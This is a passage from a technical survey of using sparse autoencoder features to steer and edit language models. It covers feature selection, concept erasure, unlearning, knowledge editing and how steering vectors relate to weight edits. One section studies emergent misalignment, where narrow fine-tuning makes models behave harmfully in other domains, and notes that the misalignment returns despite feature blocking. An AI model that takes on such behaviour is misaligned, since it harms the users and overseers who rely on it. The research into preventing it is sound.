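Liu and colleagues applied this to four existing rankings and three tasks: following the prompt when it contradicts memorised facts, writing with positive sentiment, and avoiding toxic text. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, it raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, ranking and task, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Seventeen of the gains were significant at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1. In Gemma 3 12B, eleven of twelve combinations improved, by at most 2.75 points.

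The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was for non-toxic text in Llama 2 with features ranked by difference in mean activation. This result needs some caution because when Liu and colleagues used more features in this setting, the model produced meaningless text, which counts as non-toxic. They used only 100 features in the main experiment to avoid this, and fluency stayed steady.

Similarity seems to matter for choosing the extra features. In an ablation on toxic text in Gemma 2 2B, with the ranking held fixed, the success rate was 65.6% with the core features alone, 67.0% with random additions from the pool, 68.6% with the ordinary top k and 70.2% with neighbours.

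But mistakes in the original ranking carry over into the method's results. The third-ranked feature for toxicity had a label about medical test results, and the closest neighbour the method added had a label about punctuation. The method also never tests what an individual feature does to the output. It uses steering results only for general settings, such as the number of neighbours.

Liu and colleagues support using similarity by showing that top-ranked features tend to align with the direction of a linear probe. This is weak evidence that aligned features steer well, because steering Gemma 2 2B with the probe itself produced non-toxic text 63.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% without steering.

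### Predicting how strongly to drive a feature

Even a feature that affects the output in the right way needs a suitable strength. *Look Before You Steer* tries to predict this strength from the SAE's decoder directions, before anyone runs the model. It defines the required strength of a feature as

α* = the smallest tested α that raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points

when the model runs with α times the decoder direction added to the residual stream. The experiments used 100 safety-related prompts and strengths between 0.25 and 20. The candidates were features that activated more often on such prompts than on neutral text and also shifted the model's output when clamped.

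The main predictor is neighbour density, the mean cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. Adding α along one direction also moves the activation by about αc along a neighbour with similarity c, so a push of 5 moves it by about 2 along a neighbour with similarity 0.4. If the neighbours also promote refusal, a smaller push should be enough.

The rank correlations between density and α*, leaving out features that never reached the threshold, were:

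| Model and layer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | −0.22 |

For Gemma, these figures come from SAEs with about 16,000 features. With a 65,000-feature SAE at layer 20 of the 2B model, the correlation was −0.44. A light trial edit at strength 1 predicted α* less well there (−0.34), so the geometry provided information that the trial edit did not.

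The method predicts how features rank by α* better than it predicts the value of α*. Regressions on all the geometric and activation measures explained at most 7% of the variance in α* on held-out features. Part of the reason is that the set of strengths was coarse, and all but one of the 88 responsive features at layer 20 of the 2B model needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The measures were better at separating features that needed a strength of 3 or less from the rest, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.82. The refusal detector looked for set phrases and caught only 57.5% of refusals, which probably weakens the correlations.

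In Qwen3 8B, density did not predict the order among responsive features. The 15 features that never reached the threshold tended to have denser neighbourhoods, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism in one setting, and found that the neighbours of easy features were 3.4 times as aligned with an average refusal direction as those of hard features. This suggests that crowding helps only when the neighbours share the target behaviour. If they are unrelated, crowding might only add side effects. The study covers only refusal. It also does not measure side effects, so a low α* means that a feature is easy to use but not that it is specific.

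### SAE-targeted steering

Instead of searching for a feature that steers well, one can use features to measure what a steering vector does. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, add a vector to layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and let the model write many short texts. They feed these texts back through the model, encode the activations with an SAE and average over all positions. The vector's effect is the difference from texts written without steering:

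y = mean feature activations (steered texts) − mean feature activations (unsteered texts)

The result is a list of 16,384 numbers, one per feature. One feature responds to months following a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction raised features for the digits of years, which usually come next, but did not produce more months. Similarly, steering with a feature for "say" raised one for "hello".

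Chalnev and colleagues then measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, taken from a larger SAE's decoder. Since the model is more sensitive to some directions than others, they scaled each vector to raise the model's loss by 0.5. They fitted a linear function that predicts the effects of any vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

Column j of the matrix M, written Mⱼ, is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j for its length. The constant b is the part of the prediction that is the same for every vector. To target feature j, they use

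s = Mⱼ / ‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

and rescale s to length 1. The second term steers away from the common effects in b.

This formula does not explicitly hold the other features steady. A version based on the pseudoinverse of M, which is meant to produce only the target effect, did much worse. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the scaling already handles side effects. A direction that disturbs many features reaches the loss limit at a small strength, so its measured effect on any one feature is also small.

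They compared the method with contrastive activation addition (the difference of averages) and with decoder directions on nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger. GPT-4o-mini rated the steered texts for topic and coherence, and the score is the product of the two on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the best scores over all strengths:

| Model | Difference of averages | Decoder direction | SAE-targeted vector |
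|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, average of nine topics | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 2 2B, London only | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 |
| Gemma 2 9B, average of nine topics | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

London accounts for part of the targeted vector's advantage in the smaller model, but the vector still averages 0.338 without London, compared with 0.238 for the difference of averages. In the larger model, the difference of averages did better on four topics and tied on a fifth. The texts were only 32 tokens long, and both were base models without instruction training. Subtracting Mb also appears to add proper nouns, which may have raised the coherence ratings without making the text more coherent.

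The method can target only concepts that appear in the SAE. The SAE for the 9B model had no feature specific to London, so Chalnev and colleagues combined three related features. Still, the method takes editing-aware selection further than the output score does, because it uses the SAE only to define the goal and measure the outcome, and derives the direction from the results of thousands of interventions.

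In an earlier experiment on the first Gemma model, Chalnev and colleagues also grouped features by hand using their measured effects. The features that had similar effects to the "wedding" feature concerned ceremonies, venues and the bride and groom. Features with similar decoder directions but different effects included some about parents and siblings. This is only one example, but it suggests that neighbour-integrated selection may miss features that have the right effect but whose directions differ too much from the chosen feature's.

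### Lenses, probes and SAEs compared

A lens, which projects activations onto the vocabulary, can also be used to steer a model. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared lenses with SAEs, linear probes, steering vectors and prompting in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. To steer with the logit lens, they convert an activation into one score per token, raise the score of a word such as "coffee", and convert the scores back with an approximate inverse of the output matrix. The tuned lens works the same way but adds a trained linear step.

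They used ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts. The intervention success rate measures how often the word appears in the output. A language model rated coherence, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human raters. To compare methods fairly at different strengths, Bhalla and colleagues measured the size of each edit as a fraction of the original activation:

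edit size = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

The logit lens and tuned lens reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while staying within one point of normal coherence. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits and gave worse trade-offs between success and coherence. Prompting gave a better trade-off than any of them. Every probe classified its training and test data with 100% accuracy, so poor detection could not explain why the probes steered badly. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes and steering vectors learned accidental patterns in the examples. They blame the SAEs' poor results on inaccurate labels. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee also covered beans in general.

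The test favours lenses, because each topic is a word in the vocabulary and success means producing that word. Lenses are less useful for broader concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens to make models write in French. For French, religious references and gendered language, no method other than prompting did consistently well. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage, because the edits replaced activations with reconstructions and did not restore the reconstruction error, so even the weakest SAE edit changed the activation.

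SAE edits were somewhat similar in direction to those of probes and steering vectors but almost at right angles to those of the lenses, even when all the methods succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that SAEs and probes mainly represent what the model has already read, while lenses represent the token it is about to produce. This resembles the distinction between input and output features, and suggests why a direction that detects "coffee" well may be poor at making the model write about coffee.

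## Writing feature-level changes into the weights

Clamping a feature affects the model only while the clamp is applied, so a lasting change has to go into the weights. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, while a weight matrix turns one activation into another, so the change to the feature has to be translated into a change to the weights. Some researchers use a sparse autoencoder to decompose the weights themselves. Others train the model until the chosen features behave as they want.

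### PISCES edits MLP weights directly

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduce PISCES, which erases a whole concept, such as Harry Potter or uranium, from a model's MLP layers. Since an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' value vectors, an SAE trained on the outputs can also encode the individual vectors, which shows which neurons write a given feature to the residual stream. The method has four steps:

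1. Apply the logit lens to every feature's decoder direction and keep the features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens include several words for the concept. For the culture of Greece, these words include "Greek" and "Athens". A person then rejects features that mix in other concepts, and a check on MMLU removes any whose ablation harms general knowledge.
2. Encode each neuron's vector and record the feature's activation mᵢ. Call the highest value for any neuron m̂.
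3. Select the neurons for which mᵢ ≥ τm̂, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. In those neurons, set the feature's activation to −μm̂, decode the result and write it back into the weight matrix.

Suppose m̂ is 2, τ is 0.5 and μ is 10. A neuron with an activation of 1.5 passes the threshold and its activation becomes −20, so its vector changes by −21.5 times the decoder direction. A neuron with an activation of 0.6 is unchanged. If a neuron usually has a negative activation on text about the concept, PISCES reverses the sign, because the edit would otherwise promote the concept.

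Step 4 replaces each selected vector with its reconstruction, which loses whatever the SAE did not capture. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit this loss by editing only some neurons. Adding the reconstruction error back, as Templeton and colleagues did when clamping, would avoid the loss.

They erased eleven concepts from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether the knowledge was really gone, they fine-tuned the edited models on text about each concept, leaving out sentences likely to contain answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. ELM is an unlearning method that trains a LoRA adapter to change the model's output distribution on the concept.

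| Model and method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
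| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

In Llama, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally until the relearning test, where RMU lost nearly all of its effect and PISCES kept a good part. In Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning about as well as PISCES, but it had also cut MMLU accuracy nearly in half, so its low relearning score may partly reflect damage to the model.

The result depends on the SAE having suitable features. Across the eleven concepts in Gemma, the better the selected features matched the concept, the less of it the edited model retained (a correlation of −0.72). Erasure worked well for golf and baseball and worse for uranium. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not try erasing random features of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the resistance to relearning comes from choosing the right features.

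### CRISP trains the model to suppress features

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) finds the weight change by gradient descent. It uses the SAE to choose features and to measure them during training.

To choose features, the method runs the model on two sets of text, for example virology abstracts as the target set and general biology as the benign set. It selects the k features that are active on the most additional tokens in the target set than in the benign set. Of these, it retains only those whose total activation on the target text is at least three times that on the benign text. A feature with totals of 2,700 and 600 has a ratio of 4.5, so it would pass.

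They then train a LoRA adapter with a loss of three parts:

L = α L_unlearn + β L_retain + γ L_coherence

L_unlearn is the average activation of the selected features on target text, plus a multiple of the average activation of all features on the same text. L_retain is the squared distance between the new and original residual streams on benign text. L_coherence is the same distance measured at the last layer on 20 short factual passages about the target domain, and is included so that the model can still write sensibly about that domain. Because L_unlearn uses only target text and L_retain only benign text, the model can learn to suppress a feature on target text while keeping it on benign text.

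The layers where features are suppressed do not match the layers where weights change. For biology in Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting suppressed features at every second layer from 4 to 28, but the adapter changed only layers 3 to 9, a range taken from earlier unlearning work. The SAE therefore determines what the edit should achieve but has little to do with where the weights change.

These are the results for hazardous biology in Llama 3.1 8B, where random guessing would score 25% on the first measure and a language model rated fluency from 0 to 2:

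| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

In Gemma 2 2B, RMU removed slightly more knowledge of hazardous biology than CRISP (27.8% against 29.7%, where lower is better), but CRISP kept more knowledge of ordinary biology (54.5% against 48.8%). In Llama, RMU had the better overall score on questions about Harry Potter.

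Forgetting does little to raise that overall score, which is a harmonic mean of all the measures. On biology in Llama, the unedited model scores 56.6 and CRISP 60.1. On cybersecurity in Gemma, the unedited model scores higher than CRISP, at 52.6 against 49.0. The scores on the individual measures are more informative. Ashuach and colleagues also leave resistance to extraction for future work. This matters because CRISP is aimed at models with public weights, and RMU looked similarly effective in Llama until Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained the edited model.

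CRISP selects features by their activations, which Arad and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to steering. It may still work because it doesn't need a feature's decoder direction to have a useful effect on the output. Training lowers the feature's activation by changing the computations that produce it, so a feature that detects virology may be a suitable target even if amplifying it wouldn't affect the output.

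*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. These models sometimes close the gripper on empty air and then continue as if they were holding the object. Lee and colleagues used an SAE to find five combinations of feature and image region associated with such failures, and five associated with success. They then trained LoRA adapters to lower the activation of the first five on recordings of failures and raise that of the other five on recordings of successes. Averaged over two simulated benchmarks, the share of attempts with this error fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and the share that succeeded without it rose from 27.5% to 52.2%.

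Lee and colleagues compared their method only with gradient ascent, which trains the model away from its failed actions and left it almost unable to complete the tasks. They did not test random features, but which features are chosen does seem to matter, because the error rate fell only to 45.8% when they ignored image regions and chose features from the whole image.

### Limiting what fine-tuning teaches

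Features can also restrict what a model learns in the first place. This is useful against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) for this purpose in 2025. As Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Inoculation Adapters*, CAFT removes an unwanted concept's subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning:

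h′ = h − P Pᵀ h

P defines the subspace as it does in distributed alignment search, and the directions can come from SAE features. If the unwanted direction is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The backward pass applies the same projection to the gradients, so a gradient of (−2, 1) becomes (0, 1). The model cannot lower its loss by using the unwanted direction, so it has to learn the task another way.

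Riché and colleagues tested CAFT in nine setups where the training data showed one desired and one undesired trait. In one, the data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods, though the confidence intervals were wide and the ranking varied a lot between setups. One of the best methods was their own inoculation adapter, a LoRA adapter that already produces the undesired trait. They attach it during training, so that the model has less need to learn the trait itself, and remove it afterwards.

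CAFT projects out the unwanted direction during training, but the loss doesn't penalise the model for writing to that direction as a side effect of other changes. Later layers may therefore be able to read that direction again once the projection is removed.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise such increases directly. They also choose features by intervening on them, which makes their method a case of editing-aware localisation. They start with a normal version of Llama 3.1 8B and one that narrow fine-tuning has misaligned, then select features in three stages:

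1. Find the features at layer 20 whose average activation differs most between the two models.
2. Steer with each one. A feature stays on the list if adding its direction makes the normal model misbehave and subtracting it makes the misaligned model behave better.
3. Vary the steering strength and rank the features by the largest effect they achieve before too many answers become incoherent, for example 10%.

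During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the normal model reads the same text. For features that rise with misalignment, the added loss is

L_block = average of Σⱼ max(0, zⱼ − zⱼ_base)²

where zⱼ is the feature's activation in the model under training and zⱼ_base its activation in the frozen copy. If the base activation is 1.0, an increase to 1.5 costs 0.25 and a fall to 0.4 costs nothing. Features that fall with misalignment have the same penalty in the opposite direction.

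The test was hard because the model had to learn to give bad advice in the fine-tuning task without becoming harmful elsewhere. Features found with financial advice also worked in other domains. Averaged over six of these domains, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

However, the misalignment returned with much longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers. This is to be expected if many sites can produce the same behaviour, as Wang and Veitch found for truthfulness, because blocking one site makes the behaviour harder to learn but leaves the others available.

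### SCAN stores its edits outside the weights

Repeated editing is hard on weights, because the side effects of each edit add up. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, try to avoid this by changing only a few features per fact. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder feature therefore describes part of the layer's computation. To edit a fact, SCAN takes these steps:

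1. Run the prompt and record every active transcoder feature at every layer and token.
2. Estimate the influence of each feature u on each later feature v by multiplying u's activation by the gradient of v's activation with respect to it. This approximates how much v would fall if u were zero.
3. Add up the influence along all paths. If A holds the direct influences, the total is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Then discard the weak connections.
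4. From the features that remain, take those active at the subject's last token, and train their decoder vectors until the model gives the new answer.

For step 3, suppose feature 1 influences feature 2 by 0.5, feature 2 influences the answer by 0.4, and feature 1 also influences the answer directly by 0.1. Feature 1's total influence on the answer is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

SCAN edits the transcoder's decoder weights and keeps the new vectors in a separate store, so it does not permanently edit the model. Without the store and the transcoders, the model returns to its old answers. For each new prompt, SCAN finds the important features again and compares them with those of the stored edits. If the shared features make up more than a quarter of either set, it adds the difference between the new and old decoder outputs to the residual stream.

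After 1,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were:

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.7% | 39.6% | 45.9% |
| GRACE | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| MELO | 90.1% | 59.7% | 48.1% |
| SCAN | 100.0% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

Liu and colleagues report that a model edited with SCAN kept its general abilities through 3,000 edits, while those of a model edited with MEMIT collapsed. SCAN's design helps explain this, since it leaves the original weights unchanged and most benchmark questions should not trigger an edit. MEMIT was also applied in successive batches of 100 edits, whereas in its original experiments it did well with thousands of simultaneous edits. GRACE and MELO are a fairer comparison because they also keep their edits outside the original weights and apply them only when a prompt is similar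 enough to a stored edit.

Much of SCAN's success probably comes from recognising when an edit applies. In Qwen3 8B, Liu and colleagues compared the features of each edited prompt with those of a paraphrase and of an unrelated prompt. The overlap rule was right for 42% of paraphrases and 41% of unrelated prompts when it used all the important features, and for 99% and 93% when it used only those at the subject's last token. The extra features often represented general ideas such as "language", which many unrelated facts share. This supports using the last subject token to identify a fact, but it doesn't show that the selected features are the best ones to change.

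### Projecting a fine-tuning update onto features

The strongest negative result comes from *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 3,865 number theory problems and subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. Adding this difference, called a task vector (ΔW), to the original model reproduces the fine-tuning. They wanted to add only the useful part of it, and tried two ways of finding that part with SAEs.

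Both begin by scoring the model's layers. For each feature, they divide its average activation on number theory by its average on other subjects. A layer's score is the highest such ratio among its features, and 14 of the 34 layers scored at least 4.0. One method then projects ΔW in those layers onto the decoder directions of number theory features. The other adds the whole of ΔW there, multiplied by a strength α:

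W_new = W_base + α ΔW

| Change to the model | Number theory | Algebra | Geometry | Subjects significantly improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 61.3% | 30.5% | – |
| Whole update, all 34 layers | 30.0% | 58.1% | 29.2% | 0 of 7 |
| Projected update, selected layers | 33.9% | 62.1% | 31.0% | 0 of 7 |
| Whole update, 14 selected layers | 39.4% | 67.0% | 37.2% | 5 of 7 |

The projection kept about 2.1% of the update's size with an SAE of 16,000 features and 3.5% with one of 262,000. Lei and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between decoder directions, which describe activations, and task vectors, which describe changes to weights. They conclude that SAEs can be used to diagnose where to edit but should not be used to filter the update.

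### Whether the projection had to fail

The loss of size may simply come from keeping so few directions. Projecting a matrix with n output dimensions onto k random directions keeps, on average, about √(k/n) of its size. Lei and colleagues label their projected runs "rank-3" without explaining the term. If this means three directions per layer, random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream would keep √(3/2560), or 3.4%, so a loss of about 97% would be expected whatever the directions represent. Keeping 640 suitable directions would preserve about half of the size, and the directions of a full dictionary could span the whole space and preserve all of it.

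The formula itself is also unclear. As printed, it is

ΔW_proj = Σⱼ (dⱼᵀ ΔW dⱼ) / (dⱼᵀ dⱼ)

where dⱼ is a feature's decoder direction. Each term is a single number, so the sum is a number too and cannot be added to a weight matrix. An ordinary projection of the matrix's output would be P Pᵀ ΔW, with P as in CAFT. The code is not public, so it is hard to tell which operation they ran.

Weights can be projected onto SAE directions even though they differ from activations. When a matrix writes to the residual stream, each of its columns is a vector in that stream, so an SAE direction can meaningfully describe part of the column. PISCES relies on this. For matrices that only read from the stream, one could project the input side instead.

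Size is a further confound. The projected update would need to be roughly 30 to 50 times stronger to match the whole update in size, but the best projected run used α = 0.70, slightly less than the 0.80 used for the whole update. Lei and colleagues report no comparison at equal size, and none with random directions. The evidence that filtering is worse is also weaker than the count of significant subjects suggests. Their own test, applied to the two edited models' scores (39.4% against 33.9% on 540 problems), gives z = 1.88, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The difference would be significant for the larger SAE, whose projected update did worse.

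### How well the SAE chose the layers

The positive half of the result depends on the layer scores, and small changes to the selection had large effects. Each row below uses the whole update at its best strength, and z measures the gain in number theory over the original model:

| Layers edited | Number of layers | z | Subjects improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 3.5 | 17 | 2.33 | 6 |
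| Score of at least 4.0 | 14 | 3.41 | 5 |
| Score of at least 4.0, without layers 30–32 | 11 | 3.22 | 6 |
| Score of at least 4.5 | 11 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Seven highest scores | 7 | 2.02 | 1 |
| Layers 17–27, chosen by hand | 11 | 2.59 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 4.0 to 4.5 removes layers 14, 15 and 24, and almost all of the gain disappears. Lei and colleagues infer that these three layers are essential. But they have the lowest scores of the 14 selected layers, so if they matter most, the score is a poor measure of importance. The seven highest-scoring layers also exclude them, yet updating those seven still gave a significant gain. Adding the other four layers that score above 4.5 gives the 11-layer selection that failed. That failure also contradicts the paper's statement that every unfiltered update to at least seven selected layers gave a significant improvement.

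Layer 31 has the highest score, 8.80, yet leaving out that layer and its two neighbours barely changed the result. If the score worked as a diagnosis, removing layer 31 should have made a larger difference. The result is less sensitive to the strength, α. With the 14 layers fixed, every α tested from 0.70 to 1.10 gave a z of at least 2.84.

Lei and colleagues did not test random sets of layers. The closest control is the block of layers 17 to 27, which can be chosen without an SAE. Nine of its eleven layers are also in the selection that leaves out layers 30 to 32, and judging by the z-scores, the two differ in number theory accuracy by only about two percentage points. All 14 selected layers lie in the second half of the network or just before it, so much of the benefit may come from leaving the early layers alone. Drawing 14 layers at random from layers 14 to 32 several times would test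 this. The gain from editing fewer layers looks real, since the update had no effect when applied to all 34, but the experiments do not show that choosing them requires an SAE. When Lei and colleagues targeted counting and probability instead, the effects were marginal.

### Removing directions and keeping them

The successes with PISCES and BLOCK-EM are hard to reconcile with the claim that SAEs cannot guide an intervention, but easier to reconcile with what Lei and colleagues measured. PISCES removes a few directions from a weight matrix and leaves nearly everything else unchanged, and CAFT does the same to activations. Lei and colleagues kept only a few directions, so anything the fine-tuning had learned outside them was lost. Solving number theory problems probably takes many small changes, most of which have nothing to do with features that recognise number theory.

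CRISP and BLOCK-EM avoid the problem because they never convert a decoder direction into a weight change. They define the training objective in terms of features, and training can change any weights to meet it. BLOCK-EM has the best evidence that the particular features matter, since it used only features that had been shown to change behaviour in both directions before training, and ablations afterwards supported their role. The results for PISCES and CRISP show that their complete procedures work, but without random-feature controls they are weaker evidence of how much the SAE contributed.

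## When a steering vector and a weight edit are the same operation

PISCES lost some detail when it carried a change from features to weights. For simpler interventions the translation is exact. Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear layers, which turn an input x into an output

y = Wx + b

where W is a matrix and b a constant vector called the bias. Someone can steer by changing y while the model runs, or edit by changing W and b. These are the same operation if they give the same output for every input.

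### Adding a constant vector

Adding a steering vector v to the output gives

y + v = Wx + (b + v)

so it has exactly the same effect as adding v to the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to treat steering as an update to b. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, so adding v to the stream after a layer is equivalent to adding v to the output bias of that layer's MLP.

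Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write that weights cannot absorb a constant vector. By "weights" they mean only the matrices, so the disagreement is about terms. A matrix maps a zero input to a zero output, but the steered layer maps it to v, so no choice of W alone can reproduce the steering. Many current models, including Llama, have no bias in these layers, so storing a steering vector there requires adding one.

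The equivalence also requires adding the vector at every token. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the user's prompt, whereas a bias would also change how the model processes the prompt.

### Removing or scaling a direction

CAFT removes a subspace from the activations during fine-tuning. For a single direction d of length 1, the same projection is

h′ = h − d(dᵀh) = (I − ddᵀ)h

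If h is the output Wz of a linear layer without a bias, multiplying W by the projection I − ddᵀ gives the same result. Glass and colleagues write the general form as

W′ = W + a ddᵀW

where a = −1 removes the direction, a value between −1 and 0 weakens it, and a positive value amplifies it. Amplification only scales what the layer already writes along d. If the layer writes nothing in that direction, the edit has no effect, whereas a constant vector would still add some.

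Editing one layer's matrices changes what that layer writes to the residual stream, but anything earlier layers wrote along d passes through unchanged. Zhu and Khalili (2026) point out in *WAQS* that this skip path has no weight matrix to edit. Removing d from the stream at a single layer is therefore different from projecting d out of that layer's matrices. The two are equivalent if the projection applies at every layer and to everything that writes to the stream, because then nothing writes along d.

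Zhu and Khalili also give a rule that covers both cases. Any change of the form y → My + c, applied directly after a linear layer, becomes

W_new = MW, b_new = Mb + c

For a constant vector, M is the identity matrix and c is v, while for a projection, M is I − ddᵀ and c is zero. They focus mainly on steering that adapts to the activation. They train a probe whose score is a quadratic function of the activation, then steer along the score's gradient. The gradient of a quadratic is a linear function plus a constant, so this steering can also be written with an M and a c. They prove that no other smooth score has a gradient of this form. Clamping an SAE feature can't be written this way, because the encoder's nonlinearity determines how much of the feature's direction the clamp adds.

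An experiment by Zhu and Khalili shows that adapting the steering direction to the input can matter. They steered one attention head of Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA. With quadratic steering, whose direction changes with the input, 41.6% of answers were true. When they replaced that direction with its average over the training data, the figure fell to 38.6%, below the 39.5% for an ordinary difference of averages. On a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, the gap between quadratic steering (20.4%) and its averaged version (13.5%) was larger, and the difference of averages scored 18.8%.

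### Rank-one edits as gated steering vectors

A rank-one edit adds the matrix u kᵀ to W. Its effect on the output is

(W + u kᵀ)x = Wx + (kᵀx)u

The edit shifts the layer's output along u, as a steering vector would, but it multiplies u by kᵀx instead of a constant, so the shift depends on the input x. The multiplier can be negative or greater than 1. When x is orthogonal to k, the multiplier is zero and the edit leaves the output unchanged.

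Removing a direction is a special case. The edit −ddᵀW has u = −d and k = Wᵀd, so its gate is the amount the layer was about to write along d. Adding a constant vector is the limiting case where the gate has the same value for every input, as it would if one entry of x were always 1. A LoRA adapter of rank r adds r such gated vectors together. These are the exact cases for a layer without a bias of its own:

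| Change to the output | Change to the weights | Direction added | Multiplier at input x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add v | Add v to the bias | v | 1 |
| Remove d | Add −ddᵀW to W | −d | dᵀWx |
| Amplify d by a | Add a ddᵀW to W | d | a dᵀWx |
| Add u when the input matches k | Add u kᵀ to W | u | kᵀx |

### ROME writes a steering vector into a matrix

ROME's first step is a form of steering. Let k\* be the key for the Space Needle and v\* the MLP output that ROME optimises to produce "Paris". The normal output is Wk\*, so putting v\* in its place amounts to adding

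r = v\* − Wk\*

The vector r is therefore a steering vector optimised for a single token position. Meng and colleagues stress that no weights have changed at this stage.

The second stage looks for a weight change ΔW that produces r by itself when the key appears. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) states the problem as

minimise ‖ΔW K‖² subject to ΔW k\* = r

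where the columns of K are keys that the model already uses. The constraint installs the new fact, and the quantity being minimised is the disturbance to everything else. Let C = KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. At the minimum, ΔW C must equal q k\*ᵀ for some vector q, so ΔW = q k\*ᵀC⁻¹. The constraint then determines q, which gives

ΔW = r k\*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This is a rank-one edit with u = r. For any other key k, the edited layer outputs Wk + g(k)r, where the gate is

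g(k) = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The gate is 1 at k = k\*, so the edit reproduces the steering vector there. *CoRect* (2026) derives the same update and relates it to steering the residual stream. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* interprets the minimisation statistically. If keys follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C, then of all rank-one updates that satisfy the constraint, ROME's adds the least variance to the layer's output.

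In a two-dimensional example, suppose that W is the identity matrix and that ordinary keys vary more along the first coordinate than the second, with C = diag(4, 1). The Space Needle's key is (2, 1), and the search has found v\* = (2, 5), so r = (0, 4). Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.5, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 2, which makes the gate (0.5k₁ + k₂)/2. The weight change is

ΔW = [0, 0; 1, 2]

with the rows separated by a semicolon.

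| Key | Gate | Original output | After the ROME edit | After adding r everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Space Needle in another sentence, (2, 0.8) | 0.9 | (2, 0.8) | (2, 4.4) | (2, 4.8) |
| Another landmark, (2, −1) | 0 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, 3) |

In the first row, the key matches, so the edit and the steering vector have the same effect. For the other landmark, the edit does nothing, while the steering vector moves it towards Paris as well. In the middle row, a slightly different key still produces most of the edit's effect, which is how an edit can carry over to new wording.

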